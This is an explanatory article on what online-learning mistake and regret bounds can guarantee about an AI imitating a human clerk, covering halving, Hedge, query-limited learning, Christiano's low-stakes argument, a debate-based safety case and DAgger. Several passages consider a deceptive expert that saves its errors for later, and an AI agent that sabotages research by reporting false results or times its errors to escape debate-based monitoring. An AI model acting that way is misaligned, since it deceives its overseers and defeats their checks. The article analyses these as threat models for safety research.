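# What worst-case online learning guarantees can certify about an AI that imitates humans

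## Imitating a person one decision at a time

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the imitator, learns to act by observing a person or other policy, called the demonstrator, that already does the task. Online learning is the mathematical study of programs that must predict or act while they are still learning, as cases arrive one after another. Its typical result is a proven guarantee that an algorithm makes at most a certain number of errors, whatever cases arrive. For an AI that imitates a human, such a guarantee limits how far the AI can stray from what the human would have done, including in situations nobody thought to test.

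As an example, an accounts clerk approves or refuses payment requests, and an imitator is meant to take over most of this work. One million requests will arrive. The imitator starts with one million candidate models of the clerk, each a complete hypothesis about how the clerk decides. In the simplest version, requests differ only in amount, and the clerk refuses everything at or above some cut-off. Cut-offs in whole cents from $0.01 to $10,000 give one million candidates. More complex candidates could also depend on the supplier, the date or the wording of the invoice.

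### The protocol

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, set out a protocol that fits the office well. Each round runs as follows:

1. A request arrives and the imitator sees it.
2. The imitator chooses whether to decide alone or to query, which means handing this decision to the clerk.
3. After a query, the imitator sees what the clerk decided and learns from it. Without a query the clerk's decision stays hidden, and the imitator may never find out that it erred.
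4. The money goes out or it doesn't, and the next request arrives.

The next request may depend on everything that has happened so far, including the imitator's own decisions. For example, if the imitator approves a supplier's doubtful invoice, the supplier may well send another.

The textbook version gives the learner more feedback. In the lecture notes *Online Learning* (Sutherland and Hu, 2025), the learner predicts and then sees the right answer in every round, whether or not it asked. In the office, the clerk would have to review every decision afterwards, which would save no labour. Many of the classical theorems are about this version, so a bound on errors may depend on the clerk doing a million reviews.

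Developers of most AI systems instead collect a record of what people did, fit a model to it, and deploy the model. Meta planned to collect such a record by logging its employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks, because it wanted real examples of people using computers, according to *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). Meta later decided to pause an employee-tracking programme amid security concerns, according to *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Developers also normally freeze a language model after training it. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) contrasts this practice with a new model that adjusts its own weights.

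The usual theory of training a system and then deploying it assumes that later cases come from the same source as the training cases. This assumption fits poorly when the system's actions influence what it sees next. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, warn that deployment "could lose all resemblance to the training phase". Their imitator therefore keeps learning for as long as it runs. It can query the person it imitates at any time, but the probability that it does so shrinks.

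### What "worst case" covers

A worst-case guarantee holds for every sequence of requests that its assumptions allow. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Agnostic Online Learning*, write the quantity to be bounded as a maximum. For an algorithm $A$ that makes decision $\hat y_t$ on request $x_t$, when the clerk follows rule $h$ from the class $H$,

$$M(A)=\max_{h\in H}\;\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}|\hat y_t-h(x_t)|.$$

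If we write approvals as 0 and refusals as 1, the sum is the number of wrong decisions, and a cap on $M(A)$ is a mistake bound.

Proofs usually describe the maximum as chosen by an adversary who knows the algorithm and picks each request to make it perform as badly as possible. The adversary doesn't have to exist. A bound that holds against any such adversary also holds when the season changes, the business adds a new line or a real fraudster appears, and nobody has to estimate how likely any of these is.

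These guarantees need assumptions about the right answers. Sutherland and Hu point out that an adversary who could also choose those answers freely would declare every decision wrong. Most of the theory restricts the answers through the model class, the set of all candidate models under consideration. Realizability is the assumption that the true demonstrator is exactly one of these candidates. The adversary may then send any requests it likes, but the clerk's decisions must all agree with a single candidate. *Private Learning Implies Online Learning* (2019) notes that the adversary need not choose that candidate beforehand, as long as at least one candidate fits every answer given so far.

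Realizability is a strong assumption about a human being. Cohen and colleagues rely on it but concede that there will always be some mismatch between a computational model and a real demonstrator. Without realizability, a theorem can usually bound only regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of some comparison policy.

### Weighing the candidates

Some imitators only keep track of which candidates are still possible. If the clerk approves a request for $5,000, the imitator rules out every cut-off at or below $5,000, leaving half a million candidates.

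People are seldom so tidy, and a candidate model may instead give probabilities: approve this kind of request nine times in ten. One approval then refutes nothing, and the imitator needs degrees of belief. The prior weight $w(\pi)$ of a candidate $\pi$ is the share of belief it has at the start, perhaps one millionth each. The posterior weight is its share after the imitator has seen some of the clerk's actions. In the imitator of Cohen and colleagues it is proportional to

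$$w(\pi)\prod_{k\,:\,\text{queried}}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k}),$$

where $a_k$ is the clerk's action at step $k$ and $h_{<k}$ is everything that happened before it. Each candidate's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to what the clerk actually did. Suppose one candidate gave an approval probability 0.9 and another gave it 0.3. When the clerk approves, the first gains on the second by a factor of three, and after ten such requests by a factor of 59,049. Only queried steps enter the product, because the imitator's own decisions carry no evidence about the clerk.

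With probabilities in play, "error" also needs a softer meaning. A common measure of the gap between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and otherwise its value depends on which comes first. Suppose the clerk never approves payments to a certain country, while the imitator approves one in a hundred. With the imitator first, the divergence is infinite, because the imitator sometimes does something the clerk never does. With the clerk first, it is about 0.01. Cohen and colleagues bound the divergence with the imitator first, conditional on an event of high probability. This direction is the useful one for safety because, under that condition, the imitator does nothing that the clerk never would, though it may never do some things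 that the clerk occasionally does.

### Where the requests come from

Theorems come in three main strengths, depending on how hostile they allow the sequence of requests to be. One assumes i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) inputs, meaning that every request is drawn independently from the same fixed distribution. Another allows adversarial inputs, where an opponent freely chooses each request after seeing everything that came before.

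Smoothed inputs lie between i.i.d. and fully adversarial inputs. For each request, the opponent picks a distribution that must not be too concentrated, and the request is then drawn at random from it. Plaut and colleagues call a distribution $p$ σ-smooth, relative to a fixed baseline $\beta$, if $p(X)\le\beta(X)/\sigma$ for every set $X$ of situations. For example, if σ is 0.01 and a type of request has a baseline probability of one in a million, the opponent can raise that probability to at most one in ten thousand. When σ = 1, the opponent must use the baseline distribution, so the inputs are i.i.d. As σ falls towards zero, the inputs become fully adversarial.

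How realistic the smoothness assumption is depends on who sends the requests. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) describes smoothed learning as an approximation to independence, and that seems right for the office, where ordinary business varies enough to qualify. A fraudster who submits exactly $9,999.99 every time violates the assumption, because all the probability falls on one amount out of a million. With a uniform baseline, σ would have to be one millionth or less to permit this, and then every distribution would satisfy the assumption.

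### One cut-off, two dimensions

Whether an imitator can learn a class at all depends on the kind of input. Suppose each request now has a risk score, which can be any real number from 0 to 1, and the clerk refuses every request that scores at or above an unknown cut-off.

The measure for i.i.d. inputs is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of inputs if every possible pattern of approvals and refusals on that set is produced by some candidate, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Cut-offs shatter any single score strictly between 0 and 1, since the cut-off may lie on either side of it. They cannot shatter two scores, because no cut-off refuses the lower score and approves the higher, so their VC dimension is 1.

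A class this simple is easy to learn from independent draws, provided the imitator sees the clerk's decision each time. The imitator need only err when a new score falls between the highest score approved so far and the lowest refused. Such a score is an immediate neighbour of the cut-off. At most two of the first $t$ scores are immediate neighbours, so the chance that the newest is one of them is at most $2/t$. Over a million requests, this adds up to at most about 28 expected errors.

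Now suppose an adversary chooses, starting with a score of 0.5. If the imitator approves, the clerk refuses, and the next score is 0.25. If the imitator refuses, the clerk approves, and the next score is 0.75. The adversary keeps sending the midpoint of the interval where the cut-off could still lie. An interval of real numbers always has a midpoint, so Sutherland and Hu conclude that the imitator can be wrong every time. After a million requests it could have made a million errors, and some cut-off would still agree with all the clerk's answers.

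The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of errors that an adversary can force on every deterministic learner, and the best such learner is guaranteed to make no more than that. The adversary's plan can be drawn as a tree, with a request at each fork and one branch for each possible answer. The dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every path agrees with some candidate. It is infinite for cut-offs on the interval from 0 to 1.

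When cut-offs are in whole cents, the midpoints eventually run out. A class of $n$ cut-offs has Littlestone dimension $\lfloor\log_2 n\rfloor$, so for one million cut-offs the dimension is 19. Maass and Turán showed this, and *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) extends the result to more complicated rules. No class of a million deterministic candidates has a higher dimension, because the Littlestone dimension never exceeds the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates.

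The infinite case is an idealization, because computers store scores to finite precision. Standard 64-bit numbers allow just under $2^{62}$ cut-offs between 0 and 1, so the adversary could force 61 errors. The worst-case count still grows with every extra digit of the score, while the VC dimension stays at 1.

Smoothing removes most of the difficulty, because an opponent who must spread each request over at least a hundredth of the range cannot keep hitting a gap much narrower than that. In *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021) proved that a finite VC dimension makes a class learnable under smoothed inputs, even when the opponent adapts to everything the learner does.

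### Five questions for any guarantee

Guarantees that sound alike can promise very different things. Plaut and colleagues compare three settings for online learning, and these differ in how much total regret they tolerate, in what produces the next situation, and in whether the demonstrator's answer arrives before or after the learner acts. For an imitator, five questions bring out most of what matters:

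1. What does the guarantee count? It may be the number of errors, their size or their timing. Nineteen wrong decisions could concern $10 invoices or $10,000 ones, and an adversary can send easy requests for years before the first hard one.
2. With whom does it compare the imitator? The usual choices are the best candidate in the class, picked with hindsight, and the demonstrator.
3. Which inputs does it cover: i.i.d., smoothed or adversarial?
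4. How many queries does it cost? An imitator that always queries matches the clerk perfectly and is useless.
5. What does it assume about the human? Realizability is the most common assumption. Some theorems also need the clerk to behave the same way whoever made the earlier decisions.

A guarantee relative to a demonstrator does not count copying that person's faults as an error. If the clerk approves anything from a favoured supplier, an imitator that does the same has made no error by this standard. Plaut and colleagues explicitly allow the demonstrator to be suboptimal, and in their work realizability implies nothing about how good the demonstrator's decisions are. The safety theorem of Cohen and colleagues has the same limit, since it keeps an event unlikely only if it would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge.

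Random slips are a partial exception. Ben-David and colleagues consider a teacher who follows a rule in the class but gives the wrong answer at random, with probability at most γ each time. For a finite class $H$, their learner is expected to depart from the underlying rule at most $\ln|H|/(1-2\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)})$ times. A clerk who slips at random on a quarter of requests makes about 250,000 errors in a million requests. An imitator with a million candidate rules, shown the clerk's decision every time, would be expected to make at most about 103. Favouring a supplier is part of the clerk's rule rather than a random slip, so the imitator will learn it too.

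## Regret and mistake bounds: how many errors, and compared with whom

The proof of the 19-error limit for a million deterministic candidates is short. It assumes realizability and that the imitator sees the clerk's decision after every request.

### Halving

The proof uses an imitator that keeps a list of the candidates that have agreed with the clerk so far. On each request it follows the majority of the list. When the clerk's decision arrives, it crosses off every candidate that got the request wrong. This is the halving algorithm, and Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, analyse it in a few lines. Whenever the imitator errs, at least half of the list erred with it, and the imitator crosses that half off. After $m$ errors, at most $N/2^m$ of the original $N$ candidates remain. The candidate that matches the clerk always remains, so

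$$1\le \frac{N}{2^m},\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad m\le\lfloor\log_2 N\rfloor .$$

With a million candidates, fewer than two remain after 19 errors, so the one left must be the right one. The bound doesn't depend on the number of requests, and doubling the number of candidates raises it by only one error.

Counting candidates can exaggerate how hard a class is to learn. Suppose each candidate refuses a different supplier out of a million and approves all the others. An imitator that approves everybody until the clerk's first refusal errs at most once, although the halving bound is again 19. Nick Littlestone proved in 1988 that the exact limit on errors is a quantity now called the Littlestone dimension, which is 1 in this example (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, 2023).

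Littlestone's own method, the Standard Optimal Algorithm, splits the surviving candidates into those that would approve the request and those that would refuse it. It then follows the group with the larger Littlestone dimension, even if that group has fewer members. Suppose the survivors have dimension $d$. The two groups can't both have dimension $d$, because an adversary could then force one error on this request and $d$ more afterwards. So if the imitator errs, the group that survives has dimension at most $d-1$, and after $d$ errors no further error is possible. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes the algorithm as highly inefficient in general, since finding these dimensions can take a great deal of computation.

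For some rules, the exact mistake bound is known. If amounts run in whole cents up to $10,000 and the clerk refuses those inside a single band, Daga and Ramu's formula gives 38 errors, or 169 with up to five separate bands. An imitator that picks its answers at random can do better on average, because the adversary can't foresee them. Filmus and colleagues proved that the best possible expected number of errors is half the average depth of a suitable mistake tree. For a million cut-offs, that is about ten errors.

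### When no candidate is perfect

Crossing candidates off is dangerous if the clerk doesn't match any of them exactly. A single slip by the clerk could eliminate the best candidate for good. The weighted majority algorithm lowers a candidate's weight after an error instead, multiplying it by some number $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and then follows the side with more weight. If the best candidate errs $m^*$ times, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that the imitator errs at most

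$$\frac{\log_2 N+m^*\log_2(1/\beta)}{\log_2\frac{2}{1+\beta}}$$

times. With a million candidates, $\beta=1/2$ and a best candidate that errs 1,000 times, the imitator errs at most 2,457 times.

In general, a deterministic imitator can't avoid making about twice as many errors as the best candidate. Suppose one candidate approves every request and another refuses every request. An adversary who can predict the imitator can make it wrong on all of a million requests, while one of the two candidates is right on at least half of them. The imitator has to randomize to bring its regret per request toward zero.

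The Hedge algorithm does so as follows:

1. Give every candidate a weight of 1.
2. On each request, pick a candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and do what it recommends.
3. When the clerk's decision arrives, multiply the weight of every candidate that was wrong by $e^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number fixed beforehand.

The proof tracks the total weight $W_t$. If the imitator errs with probability $p_t$ on request $t$, an inequality due to Hoeffding gives $\ln(W_t/W_{t-1})\le-\eta p_t+\eta^2/8$. The total starts at $N$, and it can't end below the weight of the best candidate, which is $e^{-\eta L^*}$ after $L^*$ errors. Adding up over $T$ requests and rearranging gives

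$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t-L^*\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The left side is the expected regret. Choosing $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$ makes the right side as small as possible, namely

$$\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

For a million requests and a million candidates, this is about 2,628 excess errors, or 0.26% of the requests. The best $\eta$ is about 0.0105, so a candidate loses roughly 1% of its weight for each error. If the best candidate errs 50,000 times, Hedge should err at most about 52,628 times.

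Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that nobody can improve this bound in general, but it is higher than necessary when some candidate is nearly perfect. Filmus and colleagues show that if the best candidate makes $k$ mistakes and the class has Littlestone dimension $d$, the lowest achievable regret is of order $\sqrt{kd}+d$. For a million cut-offs and a best candidate that makes 100 mistakes, this expression is about 63.

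### Learning only from queries

All the algorithms so far need the clerk to review every request. In *Some Label Efficient Learning Results*, Helmbold and Panizza (1997) studied a learner that sees an answer only when it asks for it. They count mistakes only on requests where the learner didn't ask, so their results fit an imitator that hands the clerk every request it would ask about.

If one candidate is perfect, the imitator can avoid all mistakes by querying whenever the surviving candidates disagree. But an adversary can arrange for a single survivor to disagree with the rest on each request, so that each query eliminates only one candidate. With a million candidates, the imitator may then have to query the clerk on 999,999 of the million requests.

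Helmbold and Panizza also analyse a cheaper imitator. When the survivors disagree, it queries with probability $L/T$, where $L$ is the number of queries the office can afford on average. Its expected number of mistakes is at most

$$\frac{(T-L)\log_2 N}{L}.$$

With 100,000 queries for a million requests, the imitator queries one request in ten. On average it makes at most nine unseen mistakes before it queries a request it would have got wrong. Each such query removes at least half of the survivors, so the average total is at most about 179 unseen mistakes. Helmbold and Panizza also proved a lower bound of $2T/(9L)$ for any imitator that follows the majority of the survivors, which is between two and three mistakes here.

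If no candidate is perfect, the result depends on what a query does. In Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's version, the learner makes every decision itself and sees the right answer on only $m$ of the $T$ requests. The excess is of order $T\sqrt{(\ln N)/m}$, or about 12,000 for 100,000 answers, ignoring constant factors. Even with only two candidates, an adversary can force an excess of $0.14\,T/\sqrt m$, or about 440. The average excess per request depends on how many answers the learner sees, so a longer deployment with the same number of answers doesn't reduce it.

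Letting the clerk decide the queried requests helps a lot. Russo, Celli and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*, take as their motivating case an online platform that moderates posts and can afford only a limited number of human reviews. They adapted Hedge to learn from $k$ queries, placed at random, on which the best action also replaces the learner's own. For large enough $k$, their bound on the regret is

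$$\frac{2T^2\ln N}{k^2}.$$

With 100,000 queries this is about 2,763 errors, close to what ordinary Hedge achieves with a million reviews. Part of the gain comes from the clerk doing better than the best candidate on the queried requests, which offsets errors elsewhere. However, the theorem assumes that the adversary fixes every request and every right answer in advance, so it doesn't cover a supplier who adapts to the imitator's decisions.

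A learner may need far fewer queries outside the worst case. Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, designed a learner that queries often enough to keep the optimal regret in the worst case. When one expert is strictly better on average than the others, this learner needs only about $\sqrt T$ queries for $T$ requests, or roughly a thousand for a million.

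### Hostile experts

These theorems belong to the theory of prediction with expert advice, in which each candidate model is an expert that recommends an answer. In Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's protocol, the environment chooses both the experts' recommendations and the right answers. The protocol therefore allows experts to be hostile, and even to collude with whoever sends the requests.

For example, suppose an attacker writes 999,999 of the million candidates and the remaining one matches the clerk. If halving sees the clerk's decision after every request, it still errs at most 19 times, because it removes the attacker's candidates from the list as soon as they are wrong. Under Hedge, the expected number of errors is at most 2,628. Both bounds hold even if a deceptive candidate agrees with the clerk for years and saves its errors for when they are useful to the attacker.

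The attacker can still cause errors up to the limit. *Toward Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System* (2020) models an expert who knows the right answers and chooses its recommendations to maximize the learner's loss. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, 2020) studies a learner with one honest and one malicious expert. The malicious expert could inflict extra losses on the classical multiplicative weights algorithm, a relative of Hedge, while an adaptive version resisted better. This is consistent with the regret bound. If $\eta$ stays fixed, the term $\eta T/8$ grows in proportion to the number of requests, and so does the extra loss that the bound allows a malicious expert to cause.

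### Nineteen errors on the nineteen largest payments

None of these bounds restricts which requests the imitator gets wrong. Suppose the office receives 999,981 ordinary requests for $100 each and 19 large ones for $1 million each, and the candidates disagree only about the large ones. There are $2^{19}=524{,}288$ ways to approve or refuse 19 payments, so a class of a million candidates can include one for each. An adversary can then make any deterministic imitator wrong on all 19.

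This imitator decides 99.998% of the requests correctly, but its errors involve 16% of the money, even though Halving's guarantee holds. Tests on ordinary requests wouldn't have helped either, because they don't eliminate any candidates.

Counting dollars instead of errors doesn't solve the problem. Hedge's bound applies to losses between 0 and 1, so if a single loss can reach $1 million, the bound is a million times larger. That makes it $2.6 billion, far more than the $119 million the office handles in total. *Online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes* identifies this dependence on the range of possible losses as a major challenge for learning to avoid catastrophes.

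Errors can also concentrate on important requests when regret is zero. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes how this can happen in *Online guarantees and AI control*. Suppose the best candidate gets 10,000 trivial requests wrong because it can't interpret a certain supplier's invoice codes. An imitator that can interpret the codes avoids those errors, so it could misjudge the 10,000 largest payments and still make no more errors overall than the best candidate.

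Christiano's remedy is to compare the learner with simple modifications of itself. One that follows the imitator on trivial requests and human judgement on important ones would have made 10,000 fewer errors than the imitator, so an imitator with low regret against it can't make all 10,000 of those errors. But with a regret bound of 2,628, it could still misjudge about that many of the large payments. Christiano calls the approach "unsatisfying".

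### When no small set of decisions matters

Christiano nevertheless prefers online guarantees to those that assume a fixed distribution of cases, which he considers nearly impossible to use rigorously in realistic situations. His 2021 essay *Low stakes alignment* describes a setting where it hardly matters which decisions are wrong. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

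For the formal version, call a system aligned if it does what its developers intend. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected total value if the AI takes action $y$ at step $t$ and then behaves as an aligned system would at every later step. Let $\rho$ be the most that the choice of a single action can change this value. Let $k$ be the delay, in steps, before the AI has learned from a decision. The goal is a total value within

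$$O(\rho k\sqrt T)$$

of what an aligned system would have achieved.

The argument breaks the total shortfall down into single decisions. Write $y_t$ for the AI's action at step $t$ and $y_t^*$ for the aligned one. Taking $y_t$ and behaving well from then on includes taking $y_{t+1}^*$ at the next step, so $U_t(y_t)=U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)$. When we add up the steps, the intermediate values cancel and the total shortfall is

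$$\sum_t\bigl(U_t(y_t^*)-U_t(y_t)\bigr).$$

Each term is the harm from one bad decision, including its later consequences. Online training with low regret keeps the sum small. If a new kind of case arrives, the AI may handle it badly for a while, but it learns from the new data and the damage in the meantime is limited.

The strength of the bound depends on how long the imitator takes to learn from each decision. Suppose no decision in the office can cost more than $100, so a million requests can cost at most $100 million. If the imitator learns from each decision within 10 requests, the bound $\rho k\sqrt T$ is $1 million. If it takes 1,000 requests, the bound is $100 million, which is no lower than the most the office could lose anyway.

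The condition on $\rho$ is hard to meet. Approving a $10 invoice could cost a company its whole bank balance if the approval gives a fraudster access to the account. Christiano also requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or take resources away from people. He doesn't regard low-stakes situations as safe by definition, because things could still go wrong through thousands of small changes that nobody understands.

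The argument also has technical gaps. It assumes that developers can train the AI on exactly the right objective. The $\sqrt T$ bound for stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks by many small adjustments, applies only to convex losses, which have no valleys above the lowest one where training could get stuck, and the losses of neural networks aren't convex. Christiano expects something similar to hold for them if the comparison is with the best model that training can find, but he calls this argument heuristic.

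For the opposite case, in which even one failure is too many, his 2016 essay *Learning with catastrophes* proposes making the errors before deployment. An adversary invents situations, the AI acts in them, and a judge decides whether the result would have been catastrophic. Each catastrophe becomes a training example, and a competent online learner can fail only a limited number of times before it learns to avoid catastrophes. In the office, the clerk would review invented million-dollar requests and the imitator would make its 19 errors on those. An exhaustive search through the possible situations takes exponential time, though, and a faster search may miss some, in which the AI could still fail after deployment. Learning from real errors that nobody can undo requires different theorems.

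### A class with no good model in it

A learner with low regret can still make many mistakes if every model in the class is bad. If the best model misjudges 200,000 requests, Hedge may misjudge 202,628 and still be within its bound. A class can also become bad over time, since models that all matched the clerk on domestic invoices might all fail when foreign ones arrive.

Christiano accepts that someone must argue separately that the class contains a good model. He hopes to make that argument possible by dividing hard tasks into easier subtasks. Developers could check by experiment that current systems can learn some of these subtasks. For others, he would argue that they are about as hard as something the AI can evidently do already. A system capable enough to have a large impact on the world should also be capable of the subtasks needed to have that impact safely. This is a research plan,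 and the regret theorems do not so far provide support for it.

A related objection is that an AI that has made 1,000 fewer errors than its bound permits may get the next 1,000 cases wrong. Christiano agrees, and concludes that the AI will need fresh feedback whenever conditions change after deployment. By then, however, people may be very slow compared with the AI they are correcting. With halving, the imitator can at least calculate how many errors remain possible. If 1,000 candidates remain, it can make at most nine more. Hedge gives no such count because it never rules out a candidate.

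### The debate safety case

The best-developed use of the low-stakes argument is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, considers an AI agent that does research for an AI company and might sabotage it, say by reporting false results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

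The developers train the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue over an answer, human judgement (in practice, a simulation of it) settles who is right, and training rewards the systems accordingly. The safety case makes four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. With such play, the system errs in at most a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate does not drift above a somewhat larger value $\varepsilon$.
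4. At an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The third claim depends on regret. During deployment, every answer and action goes through a debate, and the developers retrain the agent on the results every $k$ steps. If the agent meets new kinds of questions or begins to behave differently, the retraining should correct it.

This step isn't proved for neural networks. Buhl and colleagues take the $\sqrt T$ bound from Christiano, whose essay limits the proof to convex losses, and they add no proof of their own. They ask for evidence that the developers have set up the retraining correctly. The first claim has a similar gap, because they can't yet show that gradient descent would find near-best play in a realistic time.

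They also give a version of the bound for a training signal that is sometimes wrong:

$$O(\rho k\sqrt T+\rho\varepsilon'T).$$

The second term grows linearly with the number of steps. If the signal leads to errors in one case per thousand, a million steps add 1,000 times the worst loss from a single decision. More training doesn't remove this term, because the agent is learning from the faulty signal.

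For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible, then argue that successful sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent can manage in one run. If a run has 10,000 actions and the error rate is one in a thousand, the expected number of bad actions is about ten, so the argument works only if sabotage requires many more than ten. But this calculation assumes that the error rate holds within each run. An average of one in a thousand over a million actions allows 1,000 errors, and all of them could fall in the same run. Frequent retraining would interrupt these errors only if the debates detect them, and a scheming agent would choose errors that the debates miss.

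Buhl and colleagues concede that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes work on alignment safety cases more generally for departing from practice in established safety-critical industries, where a safety case guides how hazards are handled throughout a system's life. The debate sketch at least includes continued checks and training after deployment. But an overall error rate counts all errors equally, so an assessor would need a separate analysis of which errors could cause which harms.

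Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the third and fourth claims both fail in high-stakes settings. One of their ideas is to let the agent propose many actions and to apply something like online training to the proposals before it carries any out. They expect this might repair the third claim but not completely repair the fourth, because one harmful action could still get through.

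## How an imitator's own errors change the situations it meets

Regret and mistake bounds measure an imitator's performance on the requests it received. They hold even if its own decisions influenced those requests, but they don't account for the requests the clerk would have received instead. Suppose the imitator pays a doubtful invoice that the clerk would have refused, and the supplier responds by sending fifty more. If the imitator refuses all fifty, it has made one error, even though the clerk would never have received those fifty invoices.

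The problem is worse when developers train an imitator on a record and then deploy it, because the record contains only situations that the clerk's own decisions produced. A clerk who never pays an invoice twice leaves no example of an account with a double payment. An imitator that predicts 99.9% of the recorded decisions correctly may still handle such an account badly once it has created one, and that error may lead to an even less familiar account, a process called compounding error.

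### The quadratic bound for behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning is the usual name for training on a record and then deploying. The classical bound is about episodes, which are runs of $T$ steps after which the environment starts afresh. In the office, let an episode be 100 requests from one supplier, so $T$ is now 100 rather than a million. Each step costs between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of $T$. If the imitator errs at an average rate of $\varepsilon$ per step in the clerk's situations, the argument runs as follows:

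1. Start the clerk and the imitator on the same episode. Until they first disagree they face the same requests, so the first disagreement comes in a situation that the clerk produced.
2. In the clerk's situations the imitator errs $T\varepsilon$ times per episode on average. The chance of any disagreement is therefore at most $T\varepsilon$.
3. After a disagreement the record offers no guidance, and the imitator may incur the full cost at every step, which adds at most $T$.
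4. The expected extra cost is at most $T\varepsilon\times T=T^2\varepsilon$.

With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $T=100$, at most one episode in ten contains an error, and the expected extra cost is at most 10 per episode. If errors had no effect on later requests, that bound would be 0.1.

An imitator does this badly if it errs on the first request in one episode out of ten, never errs otherwise in the clerk's situations, and gets everything wrong after an error. Its average error rate on the record is 0.001, but it makes 10 errors per episode on average. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, also quote a less extreme case, in which each output builds on the one before, so one error leaves the later outputs wrong until a second error happens to cancel it. Their formula gives about 4.7 errors per episode for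 the same $\varepsilon$ and $T$.

### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is to collect the demonstrator's answers in the situations that the imitator gets itself into. They call the algorithm DAgger, for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the demonstrator for some episodes and train a first imitator on the record.
2. Run the current imitator and note every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what it would have done in each of them.
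4. Add these answers to the dataset and retrain on all of it.
5. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep the version that does best in validation.

The demonstrator's answers in step 3 normally come too late to change what happened, so the imitator's errors during training have real consequences. In a variant, the demonstrator acts in place of the imitator at a random share of the time steps in early rounds.

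To see what this gains, let $\varepsilon$ now be the final imitator's error rate in the situations it produces itself. Imagine that the imitator decides the first $t$ requests of an episode and the clerk decides the rest. Moving the handover one request later changes a single decision, and the change matters only if the two would disagree. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Adding up all $T$ moves, and writing $J$ for expected total cost,

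$$J(\text{imitator})\le J(\text{demonstrator})+uT\varepsilon .$$

Christiano's low-stakes argument adds up single decisions in the same way, with an aligned system taking over instead of the demonstrator.

The value of $u$ is smaller when mistakes are easier to correct. If the clerk can correct a wrong payment at a total cost of 3, the bound for $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $T=100$ is 0.3. If one wrong payment can spoil the whole episode, $u$ is 100 and the bound is 10 again.

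The remaining task is to make $\varepsilon$ small in situations that keep changing as the imitator changes, and a no-regret learner, whose average regret goes to zero, can do that. Each round of DAgger counts as one step of online learning, and the loss in round $i$ is the error rate in the situations that version $i$ reached. After $N$ rounds, the versions' average error rate, each in its own situations, is at most $\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N$. Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single candidate on everything collected, and $\gamma_N$ is the average regret. At least one version is no worse than the average. For strongly convex losses $\gamma_N$ falls roughly as $1/N$, so a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$ gives

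$$J(\text{imitator})\le J(\text{demonstrator})+uT\varepsilon_N+O(1).$$

This version assumes unlimited episodes in every round. With only a few per round, the proof requires about $u^2T^2$ rounds, or 90,000 when $u=3$ and $T=100$, ignoring constants and a logarithm. Also, $\varepsilon_N$ covers the messes that early versions made, and a candidate that fits the clerk's routine work may fit the clerk's handling of those messes poorly.

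In tests the gains came much faster. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in a video game on a track that floats in space. A program that cloned a human driver didn't improve with more data, because nearly all the laps looked alike and none showed how to recover. The kart trained with DAgger stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the demonstrator always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned player often got stuck right up against one. Players trained with DAgger reached such places in training and learned to get out. In handwriting recognition, where only the previously predicted letter feeds back into the input, DAgger raised accuracy slightly, from 83.6% to 85.5%.

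### When plain cloning is enough

For years these results suggested that cloning was inherently worse than interactive training. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that under certain conditions cloning can avoid the quadratic penalty without interaction.

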